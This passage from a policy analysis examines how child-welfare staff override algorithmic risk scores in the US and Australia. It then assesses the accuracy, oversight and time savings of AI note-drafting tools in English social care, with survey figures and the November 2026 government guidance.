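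A screener who disagreed with a high-risk default had to persuade a supervisor, and the supervisors felt watched too. They also faced pressure from the caseworkers who investigated the reports. Those caseworkers did not see the score, so a supervisor who sent them a case she privately thought unnecessary could not easily explain why. One supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers.

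Writing the reasons that the county required for an override also took supervisors time. The two supervisors the researchers observed spent six to seven minutes on each decision, so a justification that took ten minutes to write would take as long as about one and a half decisions.

The tool's designers had added this step to make people stop and reflect, and the text box was also supposed to collect feedback about wrong scores. Staff told the researchers that they rarely got a useful reply, and that the replies they did get often explained why the score had been right. Several stopped giving feedback. Workers also thought they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, partly because they had given up trying to improve it. If they are right, a rising rate of agreement with the tool could result from resignation as easily as from trust.

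Kawakami and colleagues interviewed screeners and supervisors but not the managers who did the monitoring, so the case for monitoring has to come from other sources. Before the launch, administrators told Hornby Zeller Associates that they wanted more accurate decisions and more uniform screening. A county can hardly tell whether a tool is achieving either aim without knowing how often staff override it. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* notes that caseworkers vary widely in their impressions of a family's risk. Monitoring could reveal a supervisor who overrides the default only for certain kinds of family, or a fault in the model if staff keep overriding it on similar reports.

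Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders in two county agencies for *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*. Staff, especially supervisors, regarded the algorithmic tool as a compelling source of additional information and accountability, even though the group's decision might not match the prediction.

This is a good argument for reviewing overrides, but a weaker one for monitoring their rate. Suppose a supervisor handles 20 high-risk reports a month and overrides the tool on 39 percent of them on average, as Allegheny County's staff did in the tool's first two years. By chance alone, the monthly number of overrides would fall between 4 and 12 in about 19 months out of 20. A manager who asks questions after a month with 12 may be reacting to chance variation, and the supervisor learns only that disagreeing with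 the tool attracts attention. Australia's aged-care department announced similar monitoring to enforce a prohibition on overrides, whereas Allegheny County's policy allowed them and left staff to guess how many would be considered excessive.

### Signatures and text boxes

Scored checklists usually come with written rules about who may change a result and in which direction. The South Australia Department for Child Protection's *Risk Reassessment Policy and Procedures Manual* (2021) sets out one version of Structured Decision Making, for families already receiving services. A worker scores nine items at least every 60 days. A total of 2 to 5 points means moderate risk, 6 to 10 means high and 11 or more means very high. The manual recommends keeping a case open if the risk is high or very high, and closing it at the lower two levels unless there are unresolved threats to the child's safety.

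A mandatory override applies when a case meets one of four conditions, such as a non-accidental injury to an infant or the death of a sibling from abuse or neglect. The worker must then set the risk to very high, whatever the score. This gives the worker no extra discretion, because the department has decided in advance that these conditions outweigh the score.

At reassessment, a South Australian worker may use a discretionary override, based on their own judgment, to move the risk level up or down one step, with a written reason and a supervisor's approval. Suppose all four historical items apply to a mother, giving her four permanent points. She has made some progress with her case plan, which adds two more. Her total of 6 means high risk and a recommendation to keep the case open. If the worker thinks her history makes the present danger look greater than it is, a one-step override lowers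 her risk level to moderate and changes the recommendation to closure.

For a family at very high risk, the same one-step reduction would have almost no practical effect, because the case would stay open and the guidelines would still call for three face-to-face contacts a month. The worker may also keep the risk level unchanged and depart from the recommended action, provided the records explain why. The manual strongly recommends first consulting a principal social worker, and a principal Aboriginal consultant as well if the family is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

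California's initial risk assessment, by contrast, lets workers raise the scored level but not lower it. The difference may be due more to the timing of the assessment than to the place. By reassessment, the family has been receiving services and the worker can consider whether the parents are changing, which gives more grounds for lowering the rating. California also requires a supervisor to approve mandatory overrides, although workers have little choice about applying them.

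Software can make these rules stricter in practice. In Ohio SACWIS, the state's case-management system for child welfare, a worker reviewing a case must choose whether to override the calculated risk level. Declining takes one click, and the system then keeps the calculated level and disables the remaining fields. If the worker chooses to override, the system sets the level to "Intensive", and the worker must tick a reason and write a detailed explanation before anyone can approve the review.

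South Australia's rules somewhat reduce the extra burden of disagreeing with the tool, because a supervisor must review and approve every reassessment, whether or not the worker changed the result. An override still needs a written reason, and how much that deters workers probably depends on how the supervisor responds to their first few overrides.

### Too tight and too loose

Workers who use the same risk assessment tool can have very different amounts of authority. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, a university news article, describes research by Emily Bosk and Megan Feely, who reviewed policies and interviewed caseworkers and supervisors in two American states that used Structured Decision Making's risk assessment. In one state, the legislature had made the tool mandatory, and the agency used it in place of clinical judgment. In the other, workers always filled it in but mostly relied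 on their own judgment and consultation with their supervisors.

Workers in the strict state said they could use only the score to decide a case. Some changed their answers to raise or lower the score until it matched what they thought the family needed. Others escalated cases they would not otherwise have considered risky. Feely gives the example of a parent who takes antidepressants and has an autistic child. Both facts can raise the risk level, and the parent can't change either.

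The looser state kept professional judgment but lost the consistency the checklist was meant to provide. Feely partly blames the tool's developers, who intended workers to combine the score with clinical judgment but never explained how, so each agency had to work that out for itself. Two states can't show how common either arrangement is, and they probably differed in other ways too. But the comparison suggests that a formal right to override is a poor guide to what workers do. Workers in the strict state were covertly departing from the tool, and those in the looser one hardly needed to override it because nobody expected them to follow it.

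*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) is a longer study that gives a closer view of covert overrides. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 people at a non-profit agency that provides child-welfare services under contract to the state of Wisconsin. Staff had to complete CANS, a 104-item assessment of each foster child's needs and strengths. An algorithm used the answers to recommend mental-health services and a level of foster care, and to calculate how much the state would pay the foster parents.

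The payment came to dominate other considerations. The basic rate was low and good foster homes were scarce, so caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to keep placements from breaking down. Some foster parents demanded the amount they had received for their last child. The algorithm also recalculated the payment every six months, so foster parents who helped a child recover could expect a lower payment. One consultant described a child who became severely depressed around the holidays each year, when a foster parent had to stop working to provide full-time care. The assessment covered only recent behaviour, so staff edited the scores in advance.

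Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", the extra labour people do to make a faulty system produce a tolerable result. A programme director at the agency thought her staff were interpreting a policy, as they did with every other, and rejected the idea that they were gaming the algorithm.

That defence is persuasive for the child with the yearly depression, whose edited score was arguably more accurate than the honest one. It is weaker for the rest, because the false answers led the agency to send some children to therapy they did not need, and its data no longer reflected how the children were doing. An open override would have let a caseworker raise the payment without changing the description of the child. The manipulation also partly supports Allegheny County's decision to withhold its model's details, although in Wisconsin money was at stake as well as a worker's opinion.

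### Blame, mostly feared

According to UConn Today, the public responds quickly when a child dies or is seriously injured, but few people outside the family see the harm from a needless investigation. In both cases, people often blame the caseworker. The article presents this as background, not as a finding. None of the researchers discussed here followed an agency after a child's death, so they have no direct evidence of how such blame affects overrides.

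Some workers did worry about more routine criticism. The Allegheny County supervisor feared being accused of not using the tool, even in a normal month with no tragedy to explain. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to screen out a report "because of the score." The comment suggests that a visible score can make workers anxious about how a later reviewer will see their decision, even when they have no doubt about the decision itself.

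Fear of missing a child in danger would also fit the results of Douglas County's wider trial. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with access to scores became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but they were no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. But teams might have investigated more of these high-risk families simply because they believed, based on the score, that the children were in danger, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

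Saxena and Guha describe a related complaint from caseworkers in Wisconsin. They had to collect and enter the data for an algorithm that took part of the decision away from them, yet the agency still expected them to take responsibility if the result went badly for a family. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that these caseworkers regained some control by changing the data.

### Supervision that looks at the reasoning

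Child-welfare agencies have many new workers, who depend more on their supervisors than experienced workers do. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* reports that American caseworkers have spent less than two years in their positions on average. Saxena and Guha cite research suggesting that the job takes about two years to learn, so an agency with that much turnover may lose many workers around the time they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. At the Wisconsin agency, newcomers also learned from experienced colleagues how to adjust the CANS answers without raising suspicion.

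Supervisors there had little time to teach them anything else. Each managed six to eight case managers and oversaw about 140 cases, so spending fifteen minutes a month on every case would have taken 35 hours. A supervisor with so little time can check that a form is complete or that a worker has followed the recommendation, but can seldom ask how the worker reached a decision.

The agency had found a partial answer in a second tool, 7ei, which its own leadership had designed. A team uses it to score a case on seven aspects of a child's trauma and recovery, such as relationships and the ability to regulate emotions. It does not predict an outcome or recommend a placement. The team tracks the scores over time, and if one falls, the caseworker consults a clinical supervisor and they agree on what to do next.

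Staff scored cases in meetings where experienced colleagues went through the case with the caseworker and her supervisor. Only one person at each meeting needed training in the scoring rules, so the others were free to talk. One supervisor told the researchers that she found these conversations the most useful part, because discussing why a child was struggling to cope led back to the child's earlier experiences.

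In these meetings, a team has to explain why a child's score fell, so it discusses its own reasoning, and a newcomer can learn from listening. Allegheny County's monthly review of overrides instead looks at how often staff rejected the default, which people can discuss without mentioning a family. The county's screeners did talk through puzzling scores informally in their open-plan office, but they told Kawakami and colleagues that they did this less often than before.

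The evidence that the Wisconsin meetings improved decisions is weak. In Saxena and Guha's study, staff said that outcomes improved for some families, but there was no comparison group. The researchers deliberately interviewed experienced people who attended the meetings regularly. Only two of the 20 were case managers, and those who had already quit, perhaps because of poor supervision, were not interviewed. The agency had also spent heavily on training and specialist consultants, so the tool alone may explain little of any improvement.

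Better supervision did not give staff the final say, because courts in Wisconsin decide whether a child goes home and the agency can only make a recommendation. One supervisor said a family might do everything the team had asked, and the lawyers might still oppose the child's return because of the parents' past. She said the lawyers, unlike the caseworkers, were not in the home every month.

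## AI that drafts assessments, and the claim that it supports rather than replaces social workers

Managers, lawyers and judges who never visit a family depend on what the social worker has written about it. Many English councils now use AI tools to draft this account from a recording of the conversation. Ministers say the tools help with paperwork without affecting professional judgment. Whether they are right depends on how well social workers can correct the drafts and what employers do with the time saved.

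### Overriding a page of prose

A call screener who disagrees with a score of 19 knows what she is rejecting, but a draft assessment may contain a hundred separate statements, and no single one is the recommendation. The whole text is the default, because each statement enters the record unless the worker notices it and changes it.

Invented statements are the easiest errors to catch in an AI draft because they contradict what the social worker remembers. Slanted phrasing is harder to catch because "mother became defensive" and "mother was upset" might describe the same minute of conversation, and a tired reader could accept either. An omission leaves nothing on the page to check, so the worker has to recall the visit independently and ask what is missing.

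A social worker's corrections to an AI draft also leave little trace. Allegheny County's supervisors had to document their reasons for rejecting a default, whereas a social worker can delete a false sentence without any record of the change in the final document. A council could compare the original draft with the signed version, which would be the nearest thing to an override rate. But the comparison would count a changed comma along with a corrected fact, and it wouldn't show whether an unchanged draft needed no corrections or the social worker hadn't read it.

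### One home visit

Suppose a social worker visits Mr Hall, who has recently come home from hospital, to assess his needs under the Care Act. She must first decide whether to record the conversation so that an AI tool can draft the assessment. If he agrees but speaks more guardedly, the draft may accurately reflect what he said but miss what he would have said without the recorder. Leaving the tool off is her simplest way to override it, if her employer allows that.

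Mr Hall says he cooks for himself. The worker sees dust on the cooker and an empty fridge, but the microphone picks up only his claim. Unless she adds what she saw, the draft will be wrong about his meals even if it reports every word correctly.

The software then produces a transcript, in which "I can't get into the bath" could become "I can get into the bath". Next, it condenses an hour of talk into two pages, which means leaving things out. His daughter said she doesn't know how long she can keep this up, but she said it in the middle of a story about the cat. A summary might include the story but omit the remark, or turn the remark into "daughter provides regular support", which is true but leaves out her doubt about continuing.

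If the tool also fills in the assessment form, it sorts the material under the outcomes in the national eligibility criteria. Suppose Mr Hall can't manage two of these outcomes, washing and preparing food, and two is the minimum for eligibility. If the tool wrongly wrote "Mr Hall prepares his own meals", the form would show only one unmet outcome and he would appear ineligible. That sentence would have the same effect as a low score, even though nobody would call it a score.

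A social worker who reads the draft on the afternoon of the visit can compare it with a fresh memory and her own notes. If she reads it a week and ten visits later, her memory of the visit may come from the draft itself. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, she can read 500 words in a two-minute check, and many assessments are longer than that.

Her manager, who has never met Mr Hall, then signs off a fluent document about him. The manager can check whether the conclusion follows from the facts it gives, but can't tell that the daughter's remark is missing. Mr Hall might notice, because the council must give him a written record of the assessment, but he would have to read it closely and feel able to object.

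### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The best evidence on how staff handle these drafts comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the effects of data and AI on society. Its researchers worked across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that gives legal advice on social care. One of the researchers, Oliver Bruff, presented the results at a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest with senior managers and experts from industry and academia.

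Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some said they had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others reported occasionally saving two or three minutes. Several felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type.

Even the enthusiasts had seen errors. One draft included symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the worker removed them before the note reached the council's system. Other drafts contained wrong names, or focused on the weather rather than the intense arguments a child's parents were having at home. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

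Some workers checked each draft line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes and then pasted the text into the file. The councils and suppliers all relied on the social worker as the "human in the loop", but Bruff found very little agreement about what that person should do.

None of the interviewees thought AI errors had got into their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' work. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one interviewee's account of a child's file that contained wrong names and someone talking about their cat. A worker doesn't know about the errors she misses, so her confidence is weak evidence of good checking, though the interviewees may well have been more careful than average.

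The interviews show that serious errors happen and that some get through, but not how often. Bruff said nobody can currently say, because councils mostly evaluate the tools separately and focus on efficiency. The interviews also don't show that the old records were better, and social workers who type up four visits late at night forget things too. Imogen Parker, the institute's associate director, accepts that a responsibly used tool might produce notes as good as an overstretched social worker's, or better.

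Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, also points to an error that careful reading may not catch. If a tool consistently describes women's needs a little differently from men's, each summary could look reasonable on its own. A social worker sees her own cases one at a time, so only somebody comparing hundreds of drafts could find the pattern. The employer, the supplier or a regulator must therefore be responsible for finding it, however conscientious the worker is.

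### How far the tools have spread

In November and December 2025, the Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, surveyed the 151 councils responsible for children's services in England, and 110 replied. It published the results in July 2026 in *Data and digital maturity in children's social care*.

| Children's services in England, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI for some work | 79% |
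| Of those, use Microsoft Copilot | 95% |
| Of those, use Magic Notes, a tool built for social work | 53% |
| Have AI guidance for staff | 74% |
| Have a council-wide AI strategy | 38% |
| Have an AI strategy specific to children's services | 4% |

About 42 percent of all authorities were therefore using Magic Notes in children's services. The LGA concludes that governance has not kept pace with adoption. The 4 percent figure overstates the gap, since a council-wide strategy may cover social work adequately and most councils had given their staff at least some information. Having a written policy also doesn't mean that staff have time to follow it.

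Senior staff, including heads of data and digital services, answered the questionnaire, so it measures what councils had put in place, not what social workers did with the drafts. Councils that didn't reply were about twice as likely as those that did to have a "requires improvement" rating from inspectors. If weaker councils also supervise AI less well, these figures somewhat overstate the quality of supervision nationally.

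Only 4 percent of authorities had technology that let children or young people view their own records, and 5 percent had technology that let parents or carers view them. A mother who could read the case note might spot an invented remark at once. Most families can't see the note without requesting it, so the social worker is nearly the only person who can catch an error in the draft before it affects a decision.

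### Hours saved and errors counted

Councils' own evaluations contain many figures on time but very few on accuracy. The figures below come from the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, the webinar that CELCIS transcribed, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026).

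| Council | Time saving reported in its pilot |
|---|---|
| Kingston | 50–60% on case notes and assessments |
| Somerset | About 11 hours a week per practitioner |
| Dumfries and Galloway (Scotland) | Up to 9 hours a week on average |
| Swindon | 63% of administrative time |

The findings are consistent, and software that types up conversations clearly saves typing, but the size of the saving is much less certain. Some of the figures are staff's own estimates, and Somerset's pilot involved only 20 people. Suppliers also have an interest in the result, and Parker reports that some help to design and evaluate the pilots of their own products.

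Pilot figures also overstate what a whole workforce will save if many staff don't use the tool. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 people and has about 300 regular users. If each of those 300 saved nine hours a week and the others saved nothing, the average across everyone trained would be about two and a half hours.

Kingston measured the accuracy of its transcripts. The project team had hoped for 85 percent and got more than 96 percent. If that figure counts words, an hour of conversation at 150 words a minute would still contain up to 360 wrong ones. Most would be harmless, but one could be the "not" in a sentence about whether a man takes his tablets. The figure also doesn't cover the summary, which could be misleading even if every word of the transcript were right, because the software selects what to keep.

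An average accuracy figure can also hide higher error rates for some speakers. Bruff cited academic evidence that transcription works less well for people who have some accents or speech impediments, or whose first language isn't English. A council could report 96 percent accuracy overall even if its record of a stroke survivor's words was close to useless. Many people who need social care have difficulty speaking, so councils ought to publish accuracy for these groups separately.

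To measure how well social workers catch errors in AI drafts, a council would need experienced staff to write their own notes from a sample of recordings. It would compare these notes with the drafts, count what the AI had invented, distorted or left out, and then count how many of those errors remained after the social worker's check. The interviews show that some errors do remain, but none of the pilots above provides either count.

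The government is building its own transcription tool, Local Transcribe. According to *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), a post by MHCLG Digital, the ministry's digital team, the developers are preparing a trial with partner councils that will compare the tool with the councils' current practice. They also want to monitor quality and bias automatically, to move away from periodic manual reviews. Automated checks might well find the slow, consistent bias that worries Parker. They can compare a summary with its recording, but they can't detect Mr Hall's empty fridge, so some manual review seems worth keeping.

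### The guidance of 20 November 2026

The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published on 20 November, is England's first official guidance on AI to cover both children's and adults' social care. It sets out the joint position of that department and the Department of Health and Social Care. It is primarily for councils, although its principles also apply to other organisations that provide care, and it comes with a quick guide for practitioners. The departments call it foundational and expect to add more resources.

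The guidance covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children and families, welcomed it for keeping practitioners and their professional judgment central, and added that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing, implementing and supporting the use of AI. This matters because the Ada Lovelace researchers had found social workers carrying the whole responsibility themselves. On Trowler's account, a council that buys a tool has its own duties and can't meet them just by telling staff to check the output.

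The guidance is non-statutory, so councils are not bound by it as they are by statutory guidance, which they must generally follow unless they have good reason to depart from it. A court might still ask why a council had ignored it. But it gives no new rights to a social worker who has 12 drafts to approve by five o'clock, and it does not make it unlawful for her manager to allow only two minutes for each.

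Whatever the guidance advises, no binding rule sets how thorough a check must be or requires employers to set aside time for it. Nobody has settled how the blame should be shared if an invented sentence reaches a family court. It might fall on the worker who signed, the council that chose the tool or the company that built it. Bruff also asked how much weight a court should give to AI-drafted records, and wanted decision-makers to be able to identify them more easily. In Dumfries and Galloway, managers check that records don't look as if AI had developed them. The sensible aim is to keep each record personal to the child, but a judge reading the file would have even less reason to ask how it was written.

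Care homes and home-care agencies have separate advice, published in September. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) warns that evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalised care plans is limited, and that a member of staff must review any plan it helps to write. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) describes a survey of 26 care leaders in which checking AI text for accuracy, bias and completeness appeared as a new administrative burden. The sample is too small to represent the sector, but it suggests that headline figures for time saved may leave out the time spent checking.

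### The professional bodies

The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) recommends that social workers keep taking notes during assessments and pay attention to non-verbal cues, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*. BASW also warns that AI tools, especially generic ones, may repeat racist or sexist assumptions, misunderstand context or present false information as fact.

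Taking notes gives the worker something besides her memory to check the draft against. Like the interfaces that Buçinca and her colleagues tested, it makes people think before they accept advice. But staff then lose some of what they like most about the tools, which is not having to write while somebody is talking. Jotting down a few words in the car afterwards about what the microphone can't capture might keep most of the benefit of taking notes.

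Social Work England, the regulator, has been discussing whether to issue guidance on AI. Its *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* records one view that guidance could prevent mistakes from turning into disciplinary cases. Others questioned whether prescriptive guidance would conflict with the principle that social workers are accountable for their own practice. The objection has some force, because a detailed procedure can become something workers complete without thinking. But a worker will struggle to show that she checked a draft adequately if nobody has described an adequate check. The regulator could set a minimum, such as comparing the whole draft with notes made at the time, and still hold her responsible for what she signs.

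Neither BASW nor the government wants social workers to avoid the technology. *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026), from SCIE, a charity that advises the care sector, reports a similar view. Its contributors wanted councils to adopt AI deliberately, with a clear grasp of the law, and to base its use on professional judgment. Their worries included consent, accuracy and what the software infers about people.

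The public seems to accept AI note-taking tools provided that someone checks their summaries. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman, Salter and colleagues (2026) gave English carers one of three versions of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool took the notes and a social worker checked the summary. The third also used an AI tool but mentioned no check, and its ratings were sharply lower on almost every measure. With a check, the tool scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on providing enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case.

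These carers were reacting to a statement that somebody had checked the summary, and they couldn't know whether the check had taken two minutes or an hour. Green warned about this kind of reassurance.

### Support or replacement

Nobody in this debate proposes that software should sign an assessment. Josh MacAlister, the children's minister, said when the guidance came out that no technology can replace the knowledge and skill of a brilliant social worker. The claim that these tools support rather than replace social workers is true, but not very informative, if it is only about who makes the final decision. It can be tested if it is about which tasks the software takes over, which colleagues leave, and how the saved hours are used.

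The line between administrative tasks and practice is less clear than ministers suggest. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, compares his council's tool to a Dictaphone with a typist built in, and says staff don't ask it to analyse anything. That comparison fits a transcript, but summarising a visit also involves deciding which parts are worth keeping, which a typist didn't do. The government's announcement goes further and lists "identifying gaps in support" among the things AI can do. A tool that does this is proposing part of the assessment, which raises a serious question about whether human involvement is meaningful.

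Many people also work out what they think by writing. A social worker who struggles to explain in writing why a child seems frightened may realise that she needs to visit again. If an AI tool drafts the explanation, she may not realise this. Social Work with Adults' *Innovation, AI and social work practice* (2026), a post by a social worker on a government blog, warns that the appeal of less report writing can easily lead to the tools being used in practice itself. Nobody has measured how much thinking is lost when AI does the writing, and the loss may be small for routine notes. It is a better argument against using AI to draft the analysis in an assessment than against using it to transcribe the conversation.

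Swindon's figures are the government's main evidence that AI gives people more time with social workers. The time taken to write up an assessment fell from four hours to one and a half. The same announcement reports that the assessment conversation fell from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. So one of the three and a half hours saved on each assessment came from time the worker had spent talking with the person.

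Staff may have spent some of that hour writing while the person waited. In Dumfries and Galloway, staff said that taking notes by hand used up 30 to 40 percent of some complex meetings. Cutting 40 percent from a 90-minute meeting would still leave 54 minutes. Swindon's staff may also have prepared better, had simpler cases, or moved some of the discussion to another visit. The law requires the council to involve the person and find out what they want from daily life, so a shorter conversation isn't in itself an improvement. It would be useful to know whether people assessed in 30 minutes felt listened to.

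The same figures indicate that social workers have time to check drafts carefully. Listening again to a 30-minute recording would still leave two of the two and a half hours saved on the write-up. Social workers would lack time to check only if their employer had already assigned those hours to other work.

The case that staff and families benefit is good but limited. Social workers spend only about a fifth of their week in direct contact with people, according to Parker, and most of those interviewed said they decided for themselves how to use the time they saved. One used it to message children about things like their day at school. Another had stopped working at weekends. Morgan's council had found that its children and families staff were working nine hours a week more than it paid them for. At such a council, a tool could save nine hours a week without producing any extra visits, because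 staff would go home on time. That is still a gain, and it may keep experienced people in the job, but it isn't the benefit the government advertises.

Critics reply that employers will soon fill the freed time with more work. One manager interviewed by the Ada Lovelace researchers wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. A team leader thought targets for larger caseloads or quicker appointments might follow. Morgan said some other areas had already treated the freed time as a chance to give social workers more cases, which he refused to do because his staff were too busy as it was.

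Seeing more people can be a good use of the time AI drafting saves, since somebody waiting months for an assessment benefits if a social worker can fit in a second visit that day. One social worker was seeing four times as many people a month, and others had cleared backlogs. But if a council budgets for two visits a day based on a pilot in which staff checked their drafts carefully, and doesn't allow time for that checking, staff will have to cut something. The check is the easiest thing to shorten without anyone noticing.

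Worcestershire's plan to use AI in social care starts from a need to save money, as the council faces a £98 million budget gap next year. Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reports that the county is consulting on removing 22 full-time equivalent posts in children's and adult social care and using AI for the administrative work. Social workers would use a transcription tool, Beam Notes, which might free 20 to 30 percent of their time. The union Unison says the posts are critical to safeguarding, while the deputy leader, Adam Kent, describes AI as a way to transform services, not to remove staff.

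Kent's description is hard to reconcile with a plan that removes staff, although a council in that position might cut the same posts without AI and give social workers nothing in return. The posts are probably administrative, so the claim that AI doesn't replace *social workers* could be true. But the work would still need doing. At 37 hours each, 22 posts amount to 814 hours of work a week. If the tool didn't do that work and social workers had to, it would use up all the time that the tool had saved 73 to 110 of them. The council would also lose staff who might have noticed a wrong name in a letter or a meeting that nobody had minuted.

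The consultation hasn't ended in a decision, and one council's plan doesn't determine what the others will do. Central government does not seem to know what they will do either. In its call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children’s social care*, it said it had limited information on how councils use AI in practice. Before Dumfries and Galloway bought the tool, it recorded how its children and families staff spent their working week, and it plans to do so again after a full year of use. If staff aren't spending more hours with families by then, the council will be able to see how they are spending the time instead.
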